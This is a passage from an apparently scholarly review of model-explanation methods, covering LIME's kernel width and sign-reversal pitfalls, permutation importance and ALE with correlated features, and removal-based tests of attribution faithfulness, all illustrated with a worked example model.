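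They attribute the zeros to the order of LIME's steps. LIME draws its samples without regard to the kernel width and then weights them, so with a narrow kernel almost no sample is close enough to the case to receive much weight. In the example model at a width of 0.1, the 4,999 random samples have a combined weight of about 0.07. The case itself, which the library always includes, has a weight of 1, but one point cannot determine a slope. The ridge penalty therefore outweighs the data and reduces the coefficient of x1 from 2 to about 0.001. At a width of 0.5, the penalty still reduces it to about 1.8.

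At the default width, the ridge penalty hardly matters. Selbæk and Hammer ran LIME without bins and with 1,000 samples, and they attribute the small coefficients in their experiments to it. With that many samples, the penalty would shrink the coefficients in the example model by only about 0.6%. The broad default neighbourhood seems a more likely cause, because averaging over it can flatten local effects, as it does for x3.

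Gaudel and colleagues propose a remedy, s-LIME, which draws the samples at the chosen scale from the start. For tabular data, it draws them from a normal distribution centred on the case, with the kernel width as its standard deviation, and weights them equally. They prove that if the model is smooth, the coefficients approach its slopes at the case as the width shrinks. In the example model, the slope for x3 is 1 at every width, and narrowing the neighbourhood reduces the variation between runs. *LIME and Neighborhood* reports that Laugel and colleagues (2018) also preferred sampling locally to weighting the samples afterwards.

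Moving the library's samples to the case is not a full substitute, because they remain as spread out as the training data. At a width of 0.1, the coefficient of x1 would still be only about 0.01.

The narrowest neighbourhood can also be less useful than a wider one. A random forest's output is flat except where it jumps, so s-LIME with a small enough width gives every feature a slope of zero. For such models, Gaudel and colleagues suggest a larger width or a rule-based explanation. s-LIME also needs inputs that can vary continuously, which excludes text.

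The width should therefore match the size of the change the user cares about. If the user asks about raising an applicant's income by a tenth of a standard deviation, samples several standard deviations away are of little use. If there is no natural size, an analyst can run LIME at several widths and report whether the signs and the order of the features change.

### Coefficients with the wrong sign

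Selbæk and Hammer describe how a user of the reference LIME package can get every coefficient with its sign reversed, without any warning. When the model predicts a number instead of a class, the package stores the fitted coefficients under key 1 and a copy with reversed signs, intended for display, under key 0. Key 0 looks like the natural choice because there is only one output to explain.

For the example model without bins, key 0 holds −2 for x1 and −0.31 for x3 and x4. Ranking the features by absolute value would give the usual order and hide the reversed signs. Selbæk and Hammer found the mistake while developing their reconstruction test, in which the reversed signs gave worse predictions than always guessing the average.

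The package's `as_list` function returns the correct signs for such models, but `as_map` returns both sets, and the user must choose between them. Selbæk and Hammer now catch the error automatically by running LIME on a model known to increase with one feature and checking that the coefficient is positive. Another check is to multiply each coefficient by its feature's value, measured in standard deviations from the average, and add the products to the intercept. The total should equal the surrogate's prediction for the case, which the package also returns. In the example, key 1 gives the correct total, 2.52, and key 0 gives −2.71.

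## Computing permutation importance and ALE when features are correlated

Permutation importance and ALE, unlike SHAP and LIME, describe a model over a whole dataset rather than one prediction at a time. Both are easy to compute, and easy to interpret when the features are independent. When features are correlated, permutation importance depends on the model's predictions for combinations of values that never occur. ALE largely avoids those combinations, but its curves can miss interactions.

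### How permutation importance works

Permutation importance needs a trained model f and a table of n cases with known outcomes. The software measures the model's average error, shuffles one column so that each case gets another case's value of that feature, and measures the error again without retraining. The score of feature j is the rise in error:

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

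Here xᵢ′ is case i with the shuffled value of feature j, and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between outcome and prediction.

Shuffling preserves the feature's own distribution but breaks its connection with the outcome. The score therefore measures how much the model relies on the feature for accuracy, which can differ from how strongly the model's output responds to it. Fisher and colleagues point out that the score can be negative if the model uses a feature in the wrong direction. Suppose the outcome is −a, where a has mean 0 and variance 1, and a badly trained model returns a. Its mean squared error is 4. Shuffling a lowers this to 2, because an unrelated value has a smaller squared error on average than one with the wrong sign, so a's score is −2.

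An analyst can compute permutation importance on either the training data or held-out data. If a flexible model has used a column of random numbers to memorise some training outcomes, shuffling that column raises the error on the training data. The column doesn't help the model predict new cases, so its importance on held-out data is about zero. scikit-learn's documentation treats a feature that matters only on the training set as a possible cause of overfitting. It also recommends checking the model's held-out accuracy before computing importance, since a feature that is unimportant to a bad model could be very important to a good one.

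The scores also depend on the error measure. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model of diabetes progression has an R² of 0.356 on held-out patients. Shuffling body mass index lowers R² by 0.176, and shuffling sex lowers it by 0.056. Both drops are more than two standard deviations above zero. If the measure is average percentage error, sex no longer passes that threshold.

Because each shuffle is random, software averages the scores from several. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) reports that scikit-learn and the R package iml use five shuffles by default, and cites a recommendation of at least 30. More shuffles reduce the noise from shuffling but not the noise from sampling the cases. With 100 cases from the example model, one shuffle of x1 gives a score that typically differs by 0.8 from the average over all shuffles, and using 30 shuffles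 reduces this to 0.15. Another sample of 100 cases would typically move the score by about 1.1, however many shuffles the analyst runs.

### Scores for the example model

Suppose the outcome y in the example equals the model's output exactly, so the original squared error is 0. Shuffling x1 changes the output by twice the difference between two independent values of x1. That difference has variance 2, so the error rises to 4 × 2 = 8. Shuffling x2 doesn't change the output, so the error stays at 0. Shuffling x3 changes the output by x4 times the difference between two values of x3, so the error rises to 2 × 1 = 2. Shuffling x4 also raises the error to 2, for the same reason.

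Shuffling either x3 or x4 alone raises the error by 2, because it disrupts their whole product. Shuffling them together, with each pair of values kept intact, also raises the error by 2. Adding the two separate permutation scores would therefore count the product twice, whereas SHAP divides the product's contribution between the two features.

The permutation importance of x1 doesn't depend on its correlation with x2. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that in any linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's expected score is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. For x1, which has coefficient 2 and variance 1, this gives 2 × 2² × 1 = 8.

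### How shuffling creates off-data inputs

Shuffling one of two correlated columns breaks the link between them. Hooker and Mentch point out that in a medical dataset that records sex and pregnancy, the model would have to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In the example model, shuffling x1 has the same effect as LIME's separate sampling of each feature, so about a third of the altered cases combine values of x1 and x2 that hardly ever occur together.

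The example model's formula gives the right answer for these inputs, but a fitted model may not. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 cases in which the outcome was x1 plus a little noise. A second feature, x2, had a correlation of 0.9 with x1 but no effect of its own. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1 within the data, but they also changed with x2 in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low.

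A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf, so a leaf that covers an empty corner, where one feature is high and the other low, must also contain training cases from elsewhere. In some trees, both features are high in those cases, and in others both are low. Moving a case into the corner by changing only x2 can therefore change the forest's prediction, which gives x2 a positive importance score. Neural networks' predictions in the corners instead vary widely between training runs, which raises the error after shuffling.

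### The ten-feature simulation

To find out how much this matters for a ranking, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation the researchers could set. They drew 2,000 cases and trained a random forest, a linear model, and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They then averaged the importance ranks over repeated simulations.

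With no correlation, all three models ranked the features by their coefficients, including the tie among x1 to x5. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear model's ranking did not change. The model extends the same straight line into the empty corners, and its predictions there are right because the true formula is also linear. A linear model would not have this advantage if the true relationship were curved.

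In a second version, x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, tied with x8, so their average rank, counting from the least important, should have been 4. Larger samples removed the distortion when correlations were weak but only reduced it when they were strong. In the strong case, the rank fell as the sample grew to 5,000 cases but never went below 5.

scikit-learn's documentation warns of the opposite error. It says that correlated features get scores that are too low, because a model that loses one can still get the information from the other. In its example, a random forest trained on breast cancer data seems to have no important features at all.

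Both errors can occur in the same model. Suppose x1 and x2 are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the outcome is x1. A tree that splits on x1 and a tree that splits on x2 both predict perfectly, and so does a forest that averages them. Shuffling either column changes the forest's output by 0.5 in half of the cases, so each feature's score, measured as the increase in mean squared error, is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Shuffling the inputs to the formula that produced the outcomes would give x1 a score of 0.5 and x2 a score of 0. The forest's scores describe the forest correctly, but as a description of the formula they are too low for x1 and too high for x2.

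### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation avoids off-data inputs by shuffling a feature only among cases that are similar in the other features. In the example model, x1 has a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 once x2 is known, so its score falls from 8 to 4 × 2 × 0.19 = 1.52. The scores of x2, x3 and x4 stay at 0, 2 and 2.

This reverses the ranking, so x1 now comes below x3 and x4, although 2·x1 accounts for four fifths of the output's variance. Fisher and colleagues explain that a conditional score measures how much the model relies on information that the other features don't contain. Most of the information in x1 is also in x2. Zhu and Apley consider this a serious fault, because the scores of two strongly correlated features both approach zero however large their coefficients are. They think ordinary shuffling is better in principle and object only to its reliance on predictions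 at points far from the data.

With many features, few cases have similar values for every feature except the one being shuffled. An alternative is to predict that feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that this requires the errors to be independent of the other features, which holds for jointly Gaussian data but not in general. In the example, the prediction for x1 is 0.9·x2, and adding another case's error to it gives a realistic value. For features with hard limits, the new value can fall outside them.

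Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fix this by first using ranks to convert each feature to a Gaussian scale. They predict the converted feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and return the results to the original scale. The new values always stay within the observed range. They prove that the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly Gaussian.

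In the ten-feature simulation, the correct conditional score of x1 and x2 is 0.1667 when the features are independent and 0.0332 when the correlation is 0.9. Restricted shuffling came close to these values for the linear model and the neural network, but its results varied more for the random forest. A second method did about as well using knockoffs, which are artificial columns that imitate the features and their correlations. Statisticians developed knockoffs to limit false discoveries when selecting features.

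With ordinary shuffling, the scores of x1 and x2 stayed near 0.1667 for the linear model and the network but rose for the forest. Borgonovo and colleagues count all of these scores as errors because their target is the conditional score. Hooker and Mentch judge scores against the coefficients, and by that standard the scores for the linear model and the network were right. The network's result suggests that the distortion Hooker and Mentch found in their networks depends on how the network is trained.

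### Boston housing

Borgonovo and colleagues also studied 506 records of Boston house values, which average about $22,500. A linear regression that included the products of all pairs of features predicted held-out values best, with an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for a neural network and 0.80 for a random forest.

On inputs unlike those in the data, however, the regression's predictions were absurd. For one house with a value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP gave the property-tax rate a score of 448. Some of the altered inputs used to compute this score had predictions as low as −1000. Checking that the scores add up to the difference between the house's prediction and the average prediction would not have revealed the problem. If the average prediction was close to the average value, that difference was about −16.5, and the other features' scores must have totalled about −465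 to produce it.

Permutation importance had the same problem. Ordinary shuffling made the share of land zoned for large plots the most important feature, with a score of about 220. Restricted shuffling reduced this score to 0.72, while the knockoff version still gave 54. The crime rate's score fell from about 95 to 0.65. With restricted shuffling, the tax rate and highway access became the most important features.

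Restricting the shuffles barely affected the random forest's scores. This is probably because a tree returns averages of training outcomes, so no input can make this forest predict a negative house value. A forest's predictions away from the training data can still be wrong enough to change a feature ranking, as they were in the ten-feature simulation.

The evidence for the neural network is harder to interpret. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the effect of extrapolation as small overall, but they also report that ordinary shuffling gave highway access a score about 300% higher than restricted shuffling did, and they call the higher score inflated. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for extrapolation, also attributes such gaps to off-data predictions that inflate the score. But a gap can arise even when every prediction is accurate. In the example model, where the formula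 is exact everywhere, the ordinary score of x1 is 426% higher than its conditional score.

Looking at the predictions themselves is more informative. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the distribution of the regression's predictions before and after shuffling, and ordinary shuffling produces a long tail of values unlike any in the real data. An analyst can make the same plot for any model with little extra work, because computing permutation importance already requires those predictions. Impossible values are a clear warning, though a normal-looking distribution doesn't prove that the predictions are right.

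### How ALE builds a curve

ALE changes a feature only slightly for each case, so most of its altered inputs stay close to real ones. For feature j, it takes five steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the interval's upper edge and at its lower edge, leaving the other features unchanged, and take the difference.
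3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

In symbols, if the edges are z₀, z₁, …, z_K and interval k contains nₖ cases, the curve at a value x is

ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, rest of case i) − f(zₖ₋₁, rest of case i) ] − constant

The outer sum runs up to the interval that contains x, and the inner sum covers the cases in interval k.

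In the example model, moving any case across an x1 interval from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output by 0.2, whatever its other features are. Adding up the differences across intervals gives a straight line with a slope of 2. For x2, every difference is 0, so its curve is flat.

A simpler method would average the model's output over the cases near each value. At x2 = 1 this gives the expected output of 1.8 calculated earlier, which comes entirely from x1. ALE does not attribute x1's effect to x2 because it compares each case only with an altered copy of itself.

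A partial dependence plot (PDP) also gives the right curves for the example model, a slope of 2 for x1 and a flat line for x2. But for a fitted model, it can be badly wrong because it uses predictions at inputs outside the data. Apley trained a regression tree to predict y = x1 + x2² from the 200 pairs of nearly equal values described earlier. At low values of x1, the PDP was much too high because it included the tree's predictions for low x1 with high x2, where there were no data. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola. For 50 neural networks trained on noisy versions of the same data, the ALE curves were accurate every time, while many PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful.

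ALE also needs fewer model runs than a PDP. It needs two per case, while a PDP needs one per case for every point on the curve, so Apley calculates that a 50-point PDP takes 25 times as many runs.

ALE can still produce inputs far from the data when an interval is wide, and intervals with equal numbers of cases are widest at the extremes. With 1,000 cases and 20 intervals, the top interval for x1 in the example would run from about 1.6 to 3.2. A typical case with x1 = 1.7 has x2 near 1.5, and moving its x1 to 3.2 puts the difference between x1 and x2 almost four standard deviations from its mean. The ends of an ALE curve are therefore less reliable than the middle.

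### Turning the curve into a score

Zhu and Apley rank each feature by the variance of its ALE curve over the data. In the example, the curve of x1 is 2·x1, so x1 scores 4, and x2 scores 0.

x3 and x4 also score 0. The effect of each changes sign with the other, so the differences cancel in every interval and both curves are flat. Someone who selected features by their ALE curves would discard x3 and x4, although their product accounts for a fifth of the output's variance. PDPs are flat here too. Permutation importance and average absolute SHAP values both detect the two features.

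If x3 and x4 were jointly Gaussian with a correlation of ρ, the ALE curve of x3 would be ρ(x3² − 1)/2, because cases with a high x3 would tend to have a high x4 and the differences would no longer cancel. (Apley's 2016 paper omits the division by two, but the definition of ALE requires it.) The PDP would stay flat. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and recommends a two-feature ALE plot when interactions are strong. For the example model, that plot shows the product x3·x4 exactly.

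Zhu and Apley's remedy is a score called path ALE. It links individual differences from neighbouring intervals into many separate curves, whereas ordinary ALE averages the differences within each interval. The score is the variance over all the curves. For x3 in the example, each curve is a straight line whose slope is a value of x4, and the variance is 1. The path scores are 4, 0, 1 and 1, half the permutation scores.

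The result depends on which differences the method links. The simplest rule orders them by size within each interval and links the largest with the largest. If the model's output is jagged, this rule makes noise look like interaction. In a simulation with a random forest, a feature that had no effect on the outcome scored 0.21 under this rule, compared with 0.04 under a rule that links cases with similar values of the other features.

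A model of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington shows why the interactions matter. Judged by its ALE curve, whether a day was a working day scored only 0.09, well below the 0.26 for temperature. With path ALE, it scored 0.56, second only to the hour. The two-feature plot showed that rentals peaked at the morning and evening rush hours on working days but not on other days, so the effect of a working day depended on the hour and largely cancelled out on average.

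### Whether ALE scores are more reliable

Zhu and Apley trained 100 neural networks, each on a new sample of 200 noisy cases from y = x1 + x2², again with two nearly equal features. The two features should have had about the same score. In the most lopsided results, they scored 0.20 and 0.38 with ALE, 0.20 and 0.93 with permutation importance, and 0.69 and 0.005 with SHAP. All of the networks had similar settings and were accurate within the data, so the extra variation in the permutation and SHAP scores probably came from the networks' predictions outside the data.

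In a larger simulation with 10,000 cases, x2 and x3 had a correlation of 0.9, and x2 should have ranked higher. For a random forest, permutation importance and SHAP ranked x3 first, while path ALE gave the expected order. For a neural network of similar accuracy, all three methods ranked x2 above x3.

These results favour ALE if the aim is to learn about the process that produced the data. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the methods were judged against the true formula rather than the trained model. A network that matches the formula on the data but relies mostly on x1 elsewhere does respond differently to the two features, and SHAP may have reported this correctly.

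Borgonovo and colleagues judged two of their own ALE-based scores less favourably. In the ten-feature simulation with correlated features, the first score's values and ranking were far from those of the conditional scores. The second score gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, as if none of them were correlated.

Neither result is evidence against the scores that Zhu and Apley propose. Borgonovo and colleagues' first score averages the squared differences within single intervals without adding them up along the curve, so it shrinks as the intervals get narrower. For x1 in the example, it would be 0.02 with intervals of width 0.1 and 0.005 with intervals of width 0.05. Their second score gives equal scores to features with equal coefficients, which is an error only if correlation should lower a feature's importance.

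### Which question each remedy answers

The choice between conditional permutation, grouping and retraining depends on what the analyst wants to know. *xplainfi* (2026) describes how, in the R package of that name, the analyst can choose which other features the replacement values must be consistent with. Choosing none gives ordinary permutation importance, choosing all gives the conditional version, and choosing some falls between the two.

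An analyst can group correlated features, shuffling x1 and x2 as a pair to preserve the relationship between them. Grouping matters most when the model uses both features. For the model x1 + x2 with the same correlation of 0.9, each feature's conditional score is only 0.38 because either can largely be predicted from the other. Shuffling the pair together gives 7.6, so the model depends heavily on the two features jointly despite their low individual scores.

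scikit-learn suggests a different kind of grouping, in which the analyst keeps one feature from each correlated cluster. This requires a new model, whose scores may say little about the old one. If an analyst kept x2 from the example and dropped x1, the best new model would be 1.8·x2 + x3·x4. Shuffling x2 would raise its error by 6.48, although the original model ignores x2.

Dropping a feature and retraining also measures how well a new model could do without it. In the example, the error rises by 0.76 without x1, half its conditional permutation score of 1.52. Hooker and Mentch prove that this relationship holds approximately for linear models. They also describe a variant that shuffles the feature before retraining, which keeps the number of columns the same and makes the two models easier to compare. On the bicycle data, ordinary permutation importance ranked temperature high, but the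 variant ranked it low. Someone choosing features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which the second ranking favoured.

| Method | Question it answers | Result in the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling one feature | How much does this model's accuracy rely on the feature, if its value no longer fits the others? | 8, 0, 2, 2 |
| Conditional permutation or knockoffs | How much does this model rely on what only this feature reveals? | 1.52, 0, 2, 2 |
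| Shuffling a correlated group together | How much does this model rely on the group? | 8 for x1 and x2 together |
| Dropping the feature and retraining | How much accuracy would a new model lose without it? | 0.76, 0, 1, 1 |
| Variance of the ALE curve | How much does the feature's average effect change the output, close to real cases? | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Path ALE | The same, including interactions | 4, 0, 1, 1 |

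Computing time can also affect the choice. On a laptop, Zhu and Apley needed at most three seconds per feature for ALE and path ALE, ten seconds to a minute for permutation importance with 50 shuffles, and 12 to 40 minutes for SHAP. Conditional permutation needs a model of how the features relate, and retraining needs a new predictive model for every feature.

### Whether off-data behaviour should count

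Sarpong and Commey argue that a model's output on inputs unlike any it trained on is extrapolation and tells us nothing useful about how the model works. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) adds that a model can match the true function on all real data and still have Shapley values very different from the function's, solely because the two differ on other inputs, which no test of accuracy on real data would reveal.

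The opposing view, in line with Chen and colleagues' case for marginal SHAP, is that a model's predictions away from the data are still part of its behaviour. The Boston regression does return about −1000 for some altered houses, and the tax rate's score of 448 correctly reflects that. Such a score is also a useful warning that a mistyped tax rate could produce an absurd valuation, which methods that stay close to the data would not reveal.

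Off-data inputs can also occur in practice. Zhu and Apley, whose method avoids them, note that a correlation in the training data can weaken later if people start to control the features independently. For example, a shop that has always advertised its discounts might begin to offer them without advertising. Its sales model would then have to make predictions for combinations absent from its training data, so its behavior on those inputs would matter.

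The score of 448 is therefore faithful to the regression, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know why ordinary houses get their valuations. An analyst with that question should use a method that stays close to the data, or at least check the predictions on the altered inputs before interpreting the scores. Querying a model on inputs unlike the data also lets its supplier deliberately design it to produce misleading SHAP and LIME explanations.

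## Testing an attribution by removing features

An analyst explaining a real model has no simple formula to compare the scores with, so the usual check is a removal test, which reruns the model with features removed in order of their scores and records how the output changes. If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring features first should lower the output quickly. The test needs only the model, the case and the scores, so it works for SHAP, LIME or any other method that explains single predictions. But the removed features need replacement values, and the choice of values can determine which attribution does best.

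### The procedure

A basic removal test has seven steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Remove the top feature from the case.
3. Put a replacement value in its place.
4. Run the model on the altered case and record the output.
5. Repeat with the next feature until none are left, and plot the output against the share of features removed.
6. Take the area under the curve.
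7. Run the same test with the features in random order, and compare the areas.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses such curves, which it calls deletion curves, to compare explanations of image classifiers. The features are pixels, and the output is the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. A smaller area under the curve is better, because it means that the probability fell sooner. The paper's insertion curve starts with every pixel removed and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better.

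If Tₖ is the set of the k highest-scoring features and d is the number of features, then

deletion area = (1/d) Σₖ ½ [ f(x without Tₖ₋₁) + f(x without Tₖ) ]

insertion area = (1/d) Σₖ ½ [ f(Tₖ₋₁ only) + f(Tₖ only) ]

where k runs from 1 to d. "Without" means that replacement values stand in for the features in the set, and "only" means that they stand in for all the others.

The ranking in the first step should keep the signs of the scores. At x = (1, 1, 1, −1), the example model's output is 1 and the marginal SHAP values are 2, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Removing x3 there raises the output, because it removes a negative product. With averages as the replacement values, ranking by signed score gives a deletion area of −0.375, while ranking by absolute score gives −0.125, which is worse.

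Studies also differ in where they stop the test. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some use only the first 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. An early cut-off tests whether a method finds the few most important features, while the full curve also depends on how it orders the rest.

The random-order control matters because the area depends on the model and data as well as on the attribution. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, compares ranked removal with random removal. On one of its datasets, which consists of sentence pairs, removing the words with the highest attention weights (which set how much each word counts inside the network) lowered the predicted probability by 0.105, averaged over several cut-offs. Removing random words lowered it by 0.081, so most of that fall had little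 to do with the ranking. Removing the words that LIME scored highest lowered it by 0.437.

A low score can also look better when compared with a control. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a rank-based faithfulness score of 0.29 for SHAP on a wine-quality dataset, while random attributions score about 0.

### How the winner changes in the example model

At x = (1, 1, 1, 1), the marginal SHAP values of the example model are 2, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the marginal ranking is x1, x3, x4, x2. The conditional SHAP values are 1.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, so the conditional ranking is x1, x2, x3, x4. In both rankings x3 and x4 are tied, but swapping them doesn't change any of the areas computed below.

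Suppose first that the test replaces each removed feature with its overall mean, 0. In the marginal order, removing x1 lowers the output from 3 to 1, and removing x3 next lowers it to 0, where it stays. In the conditional order, removing x1 also lowers the output to 1, but removing x2 next doesn't change it, and it reaches 0 only when x3 is removed third.

Now suppose the test uses conditional-mean replacement, which sets each removed feature to its expected value given the features that remain. Removing x1 first lowers the output only to 1.8 + 1 = 2.8, because x2 = 1 implies an x1 of 0.9. In the marginal order, removing x3 next lowers the output to 1.8. Removing x4 doesn't change it, and removing x2 lowers it to 0. In the conditional order, x2 is removed second. No remaining feature then predicts x1, so x1 becomes 0 and the output falls to 1. Removing x3 lowers it to 0.

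| Features removed | Marginal ranking, mean replacement | Conditional ranking, mean replacement | Marginal ranking, conditional-mean replacement | Conditional ranking, conditional-mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion area | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.975 | 1.325 |
| Average area over all 24 orders | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

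Each area is the average height of four strips. In the first column, for example, the heights are 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, which average 0.625.

The marginal ranking does better than the conditional ranking with mean replacement but worse with conditional-mean replacement. In the second test it does worse even than random order, because it removes x2 last, and until then the replacement can use x2 to estimate x1. An analyst who ran only that test might conclude that marginal SHAP is worse than guessing, although it correctly shows that the model ignores x2.

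A removal test favours attributions built on the same kind of removal. In this example, each ranking gets the smallest area any feature order could get when the test replaces features the same way its attribution method does. A deletion test therefore can't settle whether marginal or conditional SHAP is right. The analyst has to decide which kind of dependence the scores should measure, then choose matching replacement values for the test.

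Matching the replacement values is not always enough. With conditional-mean replacement, the marginal ranking scores better on insertion, with an area of 2.125 against 1.875 for the conditional ranking, but the conditional ranking scores better on deletion. Both rankings restore x1 first, bringing the output to 2. Restoring x2 next adds nothing, because x1 is already known.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a similar disagreement on brain-tumour scans. They compared explanations of an ordinary classifier with those of one trained to give more consistent explanations. Insertion favoured the second classifier (0.78 against 0.73), deletion, where lower is better, favoured the first (0.36 against 0.41), and a test that removed whole regions gave both 0.57. The differences are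 no larger than the variation between the five splits of the data, so none of the three tests is strong evidence that either classifier has more faithful explanations.

Some papers use "deletion" for a different curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses it for a curve that removes the least important features first. If the replacement values are the same, this curve contains the same information as the insertion curve, so agreement between the two would not be independent evidence.

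### Measures of ranking, size and sign

Deletion and insertion use the scores only to rank the features. Doubling every score, or replacing 2, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 with 100, 0, 2 and 1, would leave both areas the same. Other measures use either more or less of the information in the scores.

*ERASER* defines two measures for an explanation that simply selects a set of features R:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

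sufficiency = f(x) − f(R only)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the selected features. Low sufficiency means the selected features alone nearly reproduce the prediction, so a lower value is better. Sufficiency can be negative if the model is more confident without the other features. To apply these measures to attribution scores, *ERASER* selects the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results.

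The prediction gap, which *OpenXAI* (2022) uses, also tests a set of top features. It changes them and measures the average size of the change in output, ignoring its direction:

PGI = E | f(x) − f(x with Tₖ changed) |

PGU = E | f(x) − f(x with all features except Tₖ changed) |

The prediction gap should be high when important features are changed (PGI) and low when unimportant ones are changed (PGU). For tabular data, the change is usually a small amount of random noise. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) adds noise to tabular features but removes words from text, so its prediction gaps for tables and text don't measure the same thing.

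Two further measures compare the scores themselves with changes in the output. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation as

corr over S of ( Σᵢ φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x without S) )

where φᵢ is the score of feature i and every set S has the same number of features. If the scores are good, the sets with the highest total scores should also cause the largest falls in output. With many features, Bhatt and colleagues estimate the correlation from a random sample of sets, and they warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

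Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error:

infidelity = E [ ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

Here I is a random change to the input. The definition treats scores as slopes, so the analyst must first divide a SHAP value by the distance between the feature's value and its replacement. That distance is 1 in the example, so the scores stay the same. An overview by DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists many variants of such measures. They change features singly or in groups and compare by correlation or squared error.

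The table gives the results for the example model. All of them use mean replacement except the prediction gaps, which use noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Measure | Better | What it tests | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | Low | Ranking | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Insertion area | High | Ranking | 2.125 | 1.875 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top two | High | Choice of top features | 3 | 2 |
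| Sufficiency of the top three | Low | Choice of top features | 0 | 1 |
| PGI for the top two | High | Choice of top features | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| PGU for the other two | Low | Choice of top features | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Faithfulness correlation, single features | High | Relative size and sign | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Infidelity, single features | Low | Size and sign | 0.125 | 0.53 |

Only infidelity tests whether the scores are on the right scale. Doubling the marginal scores raises their infidelity from 0.125 to 1 but leaves the other seven results unchanged. The prediction gap is the least sensitive to sign, because it ignores whether the output rose or fell.

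Which attribution scores best depends on how the test changes the features. This is especially clear for infidelity, because Yeh and colleagues prove which attribution is best for several kinds of change. The slope is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. The resulting fall in output is best when the test replaces one feature at a time with zero. The Shapley value is best when it replaces random sets of features, drawn with the weights that KernelSHAP uses. If the only change is to replace every feature at once, any scores that add up to the total fall in output have an infidelity of 0. In the example, this would be true of both marginal and conditional SHAP, although they disagree about x2.

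### What to put in place of a removed feature

The common replacements for a removed feature's value have very different effects. The example model outputs 3, and the table shows what happens to that output under each replacement when a test removes only x1.

| Replacement for x1 | Average output | Standard deviation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | Can be an extreme value in the original units, such as an age of 0 |
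| Mean | 1 | 0 | Can be impossible, such as halfway between yes and no |
| Marginal draw from another case | 1 | 2 | Ignores the other features and needs many runs |
| Conditional draw, given x2 = 1 | 2.8 | 0.87 | Needs a model of how the features relate |
| Original value plus noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 3 | 1 | Leaves much of the information in place |

Replacing x1 with zero or with its mean gives the same result here only because the features have mean 0. Replacing it with a random draw from its marginal distribution gives the same average output as using the mean only because the model is linear in x1. Adding noise leaves the average output unchanged because the rises and falls cancel out, so the prediction gap is calculated without regard to the direction of each change.

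Even for a linear model, which attribution scores best can depend on how the test replaces features. Take f = 2a + b, where both features average 0, and a case with a = 0.1 and b = 1. Replacing a with 0 lowers the output by 0.2, and replacing b with 0 lowers it by 1, so ranking b first scores best under zero replacement. Adding noise to a moves the output twice as far as adding the same noise to b, whatever the value of a, so ranking a first scores best under noise. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove the general result for deletion and insertion. For a linear model, the best methods under zero replacement include Integrated Gradients and removing one feature at a time, while the best methods under added uniform noise are those that report the slope.

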